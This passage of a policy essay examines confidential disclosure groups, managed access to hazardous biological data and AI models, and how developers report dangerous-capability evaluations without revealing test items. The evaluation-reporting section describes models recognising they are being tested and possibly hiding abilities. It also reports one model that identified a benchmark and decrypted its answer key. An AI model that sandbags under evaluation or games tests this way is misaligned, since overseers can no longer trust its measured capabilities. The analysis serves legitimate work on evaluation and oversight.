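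The list failed to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag secret in May 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), the researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported two related flaws to Linux's maintainers in late April and sent patches to a public mailing list. On 7 May he gave the private list the details and asked for a five-day embargo. The embargo lasted four hours because somebody else published an exploit for one of the flaws.

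This looked like a leak, but SiCk, who wrote one public exploit, denied it. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) explained that a security expert had publicly compared the patch to an earlier serious flaw, and that this comparison and the patch itself were enough to build the attack. SiCk had no contact with the private list. In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, jefftk (2026) describes Kim's approach as standard for Linux, in which developers fix the bug openly and tell only a closed list why it matters. If SiCk's account is right, attackers would have learned the secret even if all 21 distributions had kept it.

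The Conficker Working Group formed in February 2009 to fight a worm that had infected millions of Windows computers. Every day, each infected computer generated a list of 250 domain names and checked them for instructions. Researchers learned to predict the names. Microsoft, security companies, academics, ICANN and several domain registries then blocked the names or registered them before the worm's author could. They coordinated on private mailing lists and admitted newcomers whom existing members trusted.

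The worm's author soon released a version that generated 50,000 names a day across more than 100 national and other domains. ICANN helped the group reach the registries, including many national ones that it could not compel to act. A later review, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, found that the group had kept the author from taking control of the infected computers but had failed to clean them up, and millions remained infected. The group could coordinate a few hundred organisations in private, but removing the worm required action by millions of computer owners outside it.

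### Confidential groups for AI

AI companies already share some dangerous capability information with each other under a voluntary agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, signed in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six companies in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for nine safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing evaluations. Unlike TLP, the agreement therefore restricts use as well as access.

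The Forum reports that sharing has led to concrete improvements at its member companies, but it gives no figures. It also has no public log like the Linux list's that readers could use to check the claim.

The Forum is an industry club, not a multistakeholder body. Its founding mandate mentions government and civil society, but it currently plans to add more AI companies to the agreement and explore sharing with governments. It also wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from legal duties to report incidents, because companies will share less if sharing triggers those duties. That is probably true, but the separation also means that six competitors could know about a dangerous capability before any regulator does.

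Governments have their own group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members in 2024 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The founders included smaller states such as Kenya and Singapore, but no civil society organisations.

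Membership in the network of AI safety institutes does not guarantee access to sensitive information. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share ...* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts the information held by the British and American institutes into three tiers. It recommends that they share evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of incidents by default. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed evaluation methods, including elicitation, because a leak could help people misuse models. They should generally withhold pre-release test results from the network, though they might give them to particular allies. A country without close ties to Britain or the United States could therefore belong to the network and still miss the most urgent warnings.

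Other proposals would create an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, like those banks and electricity companies use to share news of cyberattacks. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the Department of Homeland Security to set one up. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 leaders and experts ranked better sharing of information and incidents as the second most important priority for AI security. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, although they would benefit less obviously from information sharing than from the auditing and testing it also recommends. The proposed system would connect AI developers, industry and government, but does not explicitly include civil society.

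Kolt and colleagues would go further than any of these arrangements. The independent experts in their plan would come from universities and civil society and would also advise governments on what developers should have to report. Unlike the developers, they would not have to contribute information in return, which makes sense because they have no models to report on.

### Legal protection for sharing and for closed meetings

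In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing signs of an attack or ways to defend against one, if they follow its rules. It also exempts such exchanges between competitors from antitrust law, and exempts what companies send the government from disclosure under public-records laws. Congress let the Act lapse on 30 September 2025, revived it in November and later extended it to 30 September 2026. Sharing after that date will have the same protection only if Congress extends the Act again. Even without the Act, companies can point to a 2014 statement in which the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law.

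The Act clearly covers software flaws that a model has found, and it might cover some jailbreaks. It probably does not cover a model's ability to help design a pathogen, because that ability does not threaten a computer system. Companies that share findings about such abilities have to rely on careful legal drafting, which the Frontier Model Forum says it has done.

Another American law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, normally requires committees that advise federal agencies to meet in public. An agency can close a meeting on certain grounds, such as protecting classified information or trade secrets, but it has to give its reasons in writing. The committee must still keep minutes and publish a summary of its closed work at least once a year. Its members must represent a fair balance of viewpoints, and it can normally only advise. The NSABB worked under this law when it met privately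 about the H5N1 papers and then published its vote. The Act does not cover international standards bodies, but they could adopt the same rules.

### Who really decides

Suppose the confidential group tells the working group that a proposed test is too easy to cheat on and recommends a replacement, but cannot explain how the cheating works. The working group has to accept or reject the advice without knowing the reason for it. After a few such reports, most members will stop arguing, and 15 people will in effect be writing the standard. Critics of confidential groups have good reason to worry about this, because the point Q in Dual_EC_DRBG got into a public standard although a member of the drafting group could not discuss its origin in public.

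A group can also gain power in an emergency. The Conficker Working Group in effect decided which domain names people in more than 100 countries could not register, though no public process had given it that authority. ICANN later published a procedure that lets certain registries request quick, confidential exemptions from their contracts during a security crisis. This is a good arrangement because the public can debate the procedure without seeing the details of any one attack.

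The working group could similarly limit its confidential group to narrow questions. The confidential group might say whether 200 secret tasks cover the skills listed in the standard, while participants on the open list decide which skills matter and what score counts as dangerous. Overreach would then be easier to notice, though the confidential group would still have some influence.

Rotating the members prevents a few people from becoming permanent gatekeepers, but it also lets more people learn the secrets. A 20-seat group that replaced everyone every two years would admit 100 people over ten years. This hardly matters on the Linux list, where a secret lasts about a week. But an elicitation method may stay dangerous for years, and everyone who has left the group could still leak it. In 2018 an outside review of ICANN's security committee recommended against term limits for ordinary members,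 and NCSG, the group that represents non-commercial interests at ICANN, disagreed. For a group with long-lived secrets, long terms with a fixed maximum seem a reasonable compromise.

Reserving seats for civil society, smaller states and other constituencies would prevent the group from becoming another industry club. But a representative who cannot reveal the evidence cannot consult the people she represents about it, so they have to trust her judgement. She is most useful to them if she can dissent publicly, even without giving technical details. Members of ICANN's committee can do this, and a public dissent would at least show the working group that the advice was disputed.

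Publishing the group's discussions after a delay would let outsiders judge its work. Members of the Linux list are told that their messages may become public. The plan was to release all of them eventually, but according to Openwall, this has not happened for technical reasons. Even so, the list's mandatory notices and published dates make it far more accountable than the GSMA panel. A group that holds elicitation methods could publish its votes and general reasons promptly, but might never be able to release the full minutes.

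Outside review could then cover what the public cannot see. The GSMA programme is reviewed every year, but by its own panel, which found it in good health in 2025. ICANN's use of independent reviewers for its security committee is more convincing. Reviewers of a group that handles software flaws can do much of their work on old cases, because those flaws are already public. If the secrets are elicitation methods that remain dangerous, reviewers need the same access as members, and the open body has to find people it can trust with the secrets.

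## Giving vetted people access to withheld material

A confidential group has a fixed list of members, so an outside expert who doubts its conclusions cannot examine the evidence. Under managed access, anyone can apply to see the withheld material, and whoever holds it checks each applicant's identity and purpose before releasing anything.

A researcher who has found something dangerous publishes the finding and deposits the sensitive part, such as data or code, with a custodian. Applicants tell the custodian who they are, where they work and why they want the material. Those the custodian approves sign terms that usually forbid them to pass the material on, and they receive only the tier that their project needs. The custodian logs what it has released and to whom. It also reviews the restriction from time to time, because material that is dangerous now may be harmless once defences improve.

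### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2023, two Microsoft scientists, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, tested this software. They used freely available AI tools to redesign the toxin ricin on a computer, and DNA companies ran thousands of the new versions through their screening. Almost all of them passed. In a Microsoft podcast, Horvitz recalls that a White House biosecurity official called this the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, borrowing the term for a software flaw that defenders do not yet know about.

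The team handled the problem much like an embargoed software flaw. The main screening tools had a first patch within a week or two, and the team then checked whether the patches worked for other proteins. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The team generated between a few hundred and a couple of thousand versions of each of 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins, then used computer predictions of the structures of about 70,000 versions to estimate which were most likely to work like the originals. Before the patches, some screening tools flagged hardly any of the versions most likely to work. Afterwards the tools caught 97% of them on average, according to the preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (2024). In July 2024 the team shared the patches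 with an industry consortium of more than 40 companies and organisations.

The 97% is an average, so individual tools may have missed more. The researchers also never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would be toxic, as The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) points out. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues later examined the question in the laboratory, using harmless proteins as stand-ins, in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. Three of its authors also worked on the original study, so it does not show whether outsiders can check the work.

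Publishing the study took far longer than patching the software. Wittmann says the team spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to include. Some of the experts they consulted wanted full disclosure, and others thought nobody should ever share such information. According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague to reproduce the work, and the reviewers asked for some of the details the team had withheld.

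The authors then sorted the sensitive material by how much it would help someone who could otherwise set up the same free tools himself. This is the marginal-risk test that Kapoor and colleagues proposed for AI models. The team concluded that much of what it had left out of the preprint was safe to publish. It withheld the rest in three tiers:

- the altered protein sequences
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software caught
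- the code that produced them

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation, holds this material. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) describes the rules. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and an expert committee decides whether to grant access. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. IBBIS can lift restrictions when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, says that most people with a good reason should get access, and that anyone refused will be told why and can dispute the reasons.

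*Science* had never used tiered access before, and Microsoft believes no other leading journal had formally endorsed it for an information hazard. It is hard to judge how well the scheme works, because Microsoft's accounts date from the week of publication and no public count of requests, refusals or waiting times seems to have appeared since. Companies and researchers are preparing for the next such flaw. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, 2026) describes a consortium that has drawn up data-sharing agreements and is setting up a standing group to coordinate the response. The consortium has already dealt with at least one other study of possible weaknesses in screening.

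### The botulinum toxin that was not new

Withholding data is more damaging when the finding turns out to be wrong. In 2013, researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported finding a new toxin from *Clostridium botulinum*, the bacterium that causes botulism, in a sick infant. It was apparently the first new type in more than 40 years, and the antitoxin they tried did not work against it. They named it type H and withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could make the toxin before doctors had an antidote.

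The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires authors to put such sequences in a public database, but it made an exception. The journalist Helen Branswell reported that the editors felt obliged to tell scientists about the toxin promptly and planned to add the sequence once someone had developed an H antitoxin. Ron Fouchier, whose H5N1 paper had caused trouble the year before, asked why the authors could not wait for the antitoxin and then publish everything.

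The editors' plan was flawed because it kept the sequence secret while the bacterium was hard to get. Other laboratories needed one or the other to develop an antitoxin, or to find out whether they needed a new one. Vetted laboratories could eventually receive the bacterium under the federal rules for dangerous agents, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, waited two years for it, according to KRCU (2014). Meanwhile, some experts had doubts about the new type, which Johnson (2014), in *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, was already calling "purported".

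When researchers from the CDC and the University of Wisconsin finally tested the type H toxin, the antitoxin in the US emergency stockpile neutralised it in mice and in nerve cells. The toxin was a hybrid of types A and F, and the existing type A antitoxin blocked it. Susan Maslanka, the study's first author, told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older antitoxin, which may have been weaker, though she called this a guess. Scientists at another federal agency knew of the early results and published the sequence in December 2014. Harvard Medical School's *Uncovering Toxin X* later called type H "a false alarm".

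The California team had good reason to be careful with what looked like a poison without an antidote, but the secrecy made it harder for others to discover the mistake. Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, praised the team for publishing the warning without the dangerous detail. But he thought other laboratories should have received the bacterium sooner, perhaps even before publication, and that the team could have shared the sequence with them in confidence. Instead, other scientists had to sequence the genome again. Keim proposed giving such data to a third party with no stake in the research, or setting a date for its release, so that scientists could not use security as an excuse to hold back their competitors.

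IBBIS comes close to what Keim wanted, but it has a stake in the research. Alexanian is the second author of the *Science* paper, and the company that led the study endowed the scheme. A scientist who suspects the results are wrong has to ask one of the study's partners for the evidence. There is no sign that IBBIS has treated anyone unfairly, but a custodian with no connection to the authors would be easier to trust.

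### Access to biological models and data

Developers can train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that AI models that predict or design proteins and genomes cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request. Developers of these models therefore depend much more on controlling who uses them.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes four levels of risk. Carter and Butchello wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, after interviewing developers, funders and security experts. Someone who uses a model through an API (a connection to the developer's computers) needs less vetting than someone who downloads it. The developer can monitor an API for suspicious requests, but someone who has downloaded a model can remove its safeguards.

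| Risk level | Example | Who may download the model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus that doctors use in gene therapy | Such users, if they have a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
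| 4, high | A model of high-risk pathogens, validated with new laboratory data | Such users, if they have a specific project that requires it | Such users, if they have a reason to need it |

Applicants need a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group to show that they are identifiable and legitimate. To show a reason, they also go through a stricter identity check, such as a video call, and give evidence that they belong to the scientific community. For a specific project, the custodian might read the grant documents or phone a colleague. DNA companies often ask for more than this before filling their riskiest orders, including a biosafety officer's signature, but they ship physical material, while a model produces only designs.

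Some developers already use simpler versions of these rules. Anyone can use AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, through a website, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download its weights. The company behind ESM3 offers the full model through an API and has published a smaller version. Users of GISAID, a database of virus genomes, provide an institutional email address and agree to its terms. Companies restrict their models for commercial reasons as well as for security.

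Stricter vetting is still mostly an idea. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends that models answer some of them only for verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work. But it notes that nobody has systematically deployed such verification for AI biosecurity. Jaime Yassif wrote in early 2026 that NTI would next define the risk levels more precisely and help build a platform to show how managed access works. She thinks restricting already public data would probably be futile, and wants to focus on the large datasets that scientists have yet to create.

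For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues favour a secure computing environment. Researchers send their code to the data, and only results that pass a check can leave. This is safer than IBBIS's method of giving the data to approved users, because researchers never hold a copy that they could lose. Health researchers have worked this way for years. O'Neil and Deacy's *Getting & Managing Data Access* describes a US collaboration that holds millions of people's medical records, where the custodian approves each person for each project and reviews every result before it is exported. Training large AI models inside such an environment would need far more computing power, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to help pay for it.

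### Delay, failure and unfair refusals

Vetting takes time even when everything goes well. Requests to use a US database on brain injuries normally take 15 to 20 business days to review, according to NIH's *FITBIR Data Access Request* (2026). The US committees that control access to human genetic data can take months. A European law has let researchers request internal data from large online platforms since October 2025. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported almost 50 requests by May, none of which had yet led to access.

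These schemes mostly protect privacy or company data, so a biosecurity custodian might be faster or slower. But even 15 business days would be too slow for an ordinary software flaw, because the Linux distributors' list allows an embargo of at most 14 days. Managed access makes more sense for an elicitation method or a biological dataset, which can stay dangerous for years.

A custodian also has to last for years. PhysioNet, which holds medical research data, warned applicants of significant delays after staff changes in the group that runs it (*Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed access*, 2026). Unlike most academic groups, IBBIS has an endowment and a plan for a successor. Carter and Butchello describe an unnamed small organisation, in circumstances much like IBBIS's, that expected to spend staff time on every applicant and might also have to pay lawyers.

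Someone who breaks into a custodian's computers could take everything at once, and every approved user with a copy is another possible source of a leak. The medical-records collaboration requires users to report leaks within two business days. Prompt reporting may limit the damage from a stolen password, but it would not make a leaked pathogen design secret again.

Wrongful refusals are harder to notice than leaks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply for a dataset and 5 of them intend harm. The custodian stops 4 of the 5 but also wrongly rejects 10% of the honest applicants, or about 100 people. The fifth dangerous applicant gets the data. Turning away 100 honest researchers to stop 4 dangerous people might still be worthwhile if the data could help start a pandemic. An appeals process that corrected nine out of ten wrongful refusals would reduce them to about 10, provided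 that the dangerous applicants did not win their appeals too.

Those refusals would probably fall unevenly. Carter and Butchello found that the usual signs of legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer, poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. The brain-injury database, for example, rejects any request from a public email service. This is an easy way to screen out impostors, but it also excludes scientists whose universities don't provide email accounts. IBBIS is more flexible and will consider a good explanation from someone without an affiliation. That takes more work than an automatic check and relies more on the reviewer's judgement.

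Some researchers may not want to apply. One person Carter and Butchello interviewed said that scientists might fear funding cuts or intimidation if they revealed what they were working on. Others pointed out that foreign researchers might not trust a platform run by the US government.

Researchers in some countries cannot get access, however much evidence they provide about their own work. In April 2025, the National Institutes of Health barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries from its controlled-access databases. Export controls cause a similar problem, because a custodian, like the organisers of a closed meeting, may need a licence to share restricted material with a foreign scientist.

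### A standard with restricted evidence

An open body may be able to accept a standard whose evidence only some members can read, depending partly on what the evidence is for. Suppose a standard required DNA companies' software to catch 97% of a restricted set of altered proteins. A company that could not obtain the set could not test its own software, which would give vetted competitors an advantage. The body would then be excluding companies from the market as well as from the discussion. It should reject such a standard unless every company has another way to get its software tested, perhaps by sending it to the set's custodian.

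Restricting evidence is easier to accept when the evidence only explains a choice, such as why the threshold is 97% and not 90%. Everyone can still follow the standard, and people without access lose only the ability to check the reasoning. That loss can be serious, as it was with the unexplained point Q in Dual_EC_DRBG.

A body that relies on restricted evidence needs some of its critics to have read that evidence. If everyone with access works for the companies that proposed the standard, or comes from the same few countries, the other members have to trust their rivals. The body could require that experts from several regions, including at least one known sceptic, examine the material before it decides. It could also ask the custodian to publish its refusals. Vivli's *Reasons for Denial of Data Requests* lists each refused research proposal for clinical trial data, with the reason for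 the refusal. Outsiders could use a similar list to check whether a custodian was refusing mostly critics or mostly applicants from poorer countries.

Non-disclosure terms can also prevent a vetted participant from explaining her objections. Because the IETF bans confidential contributions, she could bring only her conclusions to the mailing list. If she found a serious error in the data, she might be able to say only that she had seen the evidence and disagreed, which a chair could easily dismiss as an unsupported objection. The terms should let her publish her conclusions and as much of her reasoning as is safe. They should also set a deadline for the custodian to remove dangerous details, so that it cannot block her criticism by delaying its review.

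No admission procedure will satisfy members whose governments or institutions are barred by law. The body can choose a custodian in a country whose laws exclude fewer of them, although American export rules can still apply to American data held abroad. It can also ask researchers in the excluded countries to repeat the study with their own data and publish the result in the same limited form. That would be expensive and would put the dangerous material in a second place, but those members would no longer have to take the first result on trust.

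## Reporting dangerous-capability tests without giving away the tests

Most members of an open body will never apply for restricted material, so they will judge a dangerous-capability evaluation by what the testers publish, usually in a system card (the report a developer releases with a new model). Testers can publish some parts of an evaluation in full at almost no risk, but publishing other parts would give the test away.

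### The parts of an evaluation report

Suppose testers want to know whether a model could help someone work with dangerous viruses. They start with a threat model, a description of who might do harm, how, and where AI would help them. They then write the test items, choose the prompts and tools for elicitation, and grade the model's answers. They interpret the score by comparing it with a threshold and with a human baseline, the scores of people who took the same test. Finally, they draw a conclusion, for example that the model needs stronger safeguards.

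| Part | What a reader needs | What publication could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker's skill and budget, and the step where AI might help | Little, unless it identifies the most promising route to a weapon |
| Test items | How many there are, which skills they cover, and an example | Dangerous knowledge in some items, and the answers to all of them |
| Elicitation | The model version, safeguards, tools, time and number of attempts | Prompts and jailbreaks that also work on the released model |
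| Scoring | The answer format, who marked the answers, and how far the markers agreed | Usually nothing, unless the marking guide contains the answers |
| Human baseline | The people's number, qualifications, working conditions and scores | Almost nothing |
| Threshold | Which scores would cause alarm or reassurance, and when the testers decided this | Little, though a developer could aim to score just below it |
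| Conclusion | How the results led to it, and who disagreed | That the model may be worth misusing |

Even test details that are safe to publish can change what a result means. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its model o3. OpenAI used the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. In a version with one correct answer per question, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden the improvement, and explaining this would not have helped an attacker.

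In its original report, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others, although the experts had answered a harder version of one test. Readers of the original report could see that the model had improved, but not that it had reached expert level.

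The number of items is also safe to publish. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 covered a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. On a test of that length, a model that gets about half the questions right has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. Anthropic published the number of questions but described them so generally that readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or make a plan.

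Elicitation is the hardest part to report because attackers could use the same details that readers need to judge a low score.

### Three reasons to keep a test secret

Some test items are dangerous in themselves. For example, a question about how to make a virus more transmissible, if published with its model answer, gives readers instructions for doing it.

Harmless test items can also become useless once public. A model that has trained on the answers may score well without having the skill, a problem known as contamination. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repair. It had found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem for at least some tasks.

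Testers can avoid contamination by using unpublished facts. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test called Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI built it from 21 results that seven academics had obtained in 2025 or 2026 and not yet shared publicly. Once the academics publish these results, OpenAI will need new ones.

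A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, for instance by hiding an ability or refusing something it would do for a real user. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Their measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

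The evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than the previous version, but further analysis suggested that it could often tell a test from real use without saying so. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agrees with Anthropic that this has not yet distorted the results much, but expects later models to recognise tests better and mention it less. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

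Anthropic reported another case in March 2026. On two questions from BrowseComp, a test that requires long web searches, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was being tested, worked out which test it was, and then found and decrypted the answers. BrowseComp's creators had published the answers in encrypted form, which kept them out of ordinary training data, but the method of decrypting them was also public.

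A model can recognise a test by its style even when the items are secret. Testers can do more to prevent this by making the tasks look like real work and withholding details that would identify them as tests, such as the names of machines on a practice network.

Testers must keep dangerous items from attackers, but they must also keep harmless ones from the developers whose models they test, to prevent contamination. If several developers share a secret test, attackers may never see it, but any of those developers could train on it, deliberately or by accident. Testers should therefore give a reason for withholding each item. They could publish a harmless item once they stop using it, but an item that tells people how to make a weapon may have to stay secret.

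### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Their 28 criteria fall into six groups, which closely match the parts of an evaluation:

- relevance to a threat
- construction and marking of the test
- elicitation
- the model's performance
- the human or other baseline
- interpretation of the results

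Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth a whole point. For example, a developer meets the minimum for statistical uncertainty by giving a margin of error, and earns the full point by also stating how many times it ran the test. Everything has to be in a single document, so that readers do not have to search for a baseline in someone else's paper. The score measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a clear account of a bad test.

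Developers may leave out details that would help an attacker without losing points if they show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. They may also redact an example question. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example that asks for a way to modify a pathogen. They black out the pathogen, the characteristic to change and the laboratory steps, but leave in the topics the answer must cover, its approximate length, and how difficult the question is compared with the rest of the test. Readers can still see that the model has to write a detailed plan. Readers of the Claude Opus 4 report could not tell whether its 33 questions required one.

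Several of the standard's creators work for SecureBio or METR, which test models. Twenty-three experts, including some from AI companies, commented on drafts, and the creators changed or removed criteria that reviewers considered too sensitive. This probably made the standard easier to adopt, but it also gave companies some influence over what they would have to disclose.

Reed and colleagues applied the criteria to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. They counted 23 criteria, since some of the 28 are alternatives. At least one company partly met 16 of these, and at least one fully met 8. Reporting on individual tests was worse. For example, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

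None of the three companies met the remaining seven criteria. They gave no example questions, no full account of elicitation, and no clear statement of what evidence would have changed their conclusions. Security concerns could explain the first two omissions, but hardly the third. All three assessors helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might score the reports differently. However, they sent their judgements to the companies for comment before publishing.

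### System cards in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 does well on several of STREAM's criteria. Anthropic defines two capabilities that concern it. CB-1 is the ability to help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic groups its automated biological tests under CB-1 and CB-2. It states that it tested the final versions of the model unless otherwise specified, and identifies the configuration it used in each part of the card. It concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

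STREAM gives developers credit for stating in advance which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. According to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's safety policy has put less weight on such thresholds since February 2026 and more on an overall assessment of risk. An overall assessment can include evidence that no single score captures, but it is harder for outsiders to check whether the company raised its standard of proof after seeing the results. Reed and colleagues suggest a compromise in which developers publish in advance the kinds of evidence that would change their minds, without committing to a specific score.

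Anthropic does something like this after the fact. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) explains that the model did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Readers can infer that progress on those weaknesses would be a warning sign.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups biological tests by whether they bear on the company's "High" or "Critical" threshold, and puts tests that are only informative in a separate category. It labels Bio-Probe exploratory, which is useful because STREAM requires developers to say when a test is not central to their safety decision.

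An outside tester can report what the developer leaves out. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that the model scored about 61% on the VCT, compared with 21.6% for experts. SecureBio explains that this score excludes questions the model refused to answer, so it measures what the model knows, not what an ordinary user could get from it. SecureBio also states that it got access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model. STREAM includes a criterion for the time between the final report and release, because a developer with only a few days may not be able to act on the report.

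SecureBio also found a weakness in the safeguards when it asked an early version of the model to help evade DNA order screening. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of the requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. SecureBio published the figures in December, when they were of little use to an attacker. The public summary describes the finding and the fix, but leaves the methods to a separate technical report.

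### Tests that stay hidden

The VCT's 322 questions are unpublished. Developers share them with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, according to a system card quoted in TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*. The VCT is useful as a common measure because companies can report scores on the same questions, but the companies that hold the questions are also the ones with the strongest reason to want a particular score.

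SecureBio can check for some problems by changing the test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both the original VCT and a new version that SecureBio made harder to answer by shortcuts. The similar scores suggest that the model was not relying on those shortcuts. They are weaker evidence about contamination if the two versions share many questions. Only SecureBio and the developers can examine the questions, so everyone else has to rely on published descriptions and scores.

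MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that creates benchmarks, uses a different system for AILuminate, its test of whether chatbots give harmful answers. It publishes its definitions of a harmful answer and a sample of the prompts, and gives developers a larger practice set, but keeps about 12,000 prompts hidden for the official grade. Outsiders can therefore debate what the test should measure and read typical prompts, but only the people who run the official test can check that the hidden prompts resemble the public ones. If a model did much better on the practice set than on the hidden one, MLCommons would have reason to suspect that the developer had trained it on the practice prompts.

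An open standards group could copy this arrangement more easily than the VCT's, because it would not have to give the official items to any developer. But it would need someone to audit the hidden set, and independent auditors are hard to find. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), claims about AI safety still rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose.

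The evaluators have tried to set rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to control what they publish, to disclose their methods and the access they received, and to refuse any payment that depends on their findings. SecureBio says it aims to follow the Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1.

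Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has serious gaps. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it cannot stop evaluators from worrying that they will lose access to the next model if they publish a critical report. SecureBio's finding about the safeguards shows that an evaluator can publish bad news about a company it depends on. But OpenAI had already fixed that problem, and publishing the finding would have been a harder test of independence if OpenAI had refused to fix it.

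### What the law lets companies remove

The European Union and California both require companies to publish some information about their risk assessments but let them remove sensitive parts. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show compliance by following the safety and security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice. These duties began to apply in August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission due to start a year later.

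Under the Code, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a full report on each model and may redact it only if national security law requires redaction. The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials see some of the actual test. The public gets only a summary of the results and safeguards, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The developer may leave out anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

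The Code also normally requires outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* is a workshop report on how qualified and independent they should be.

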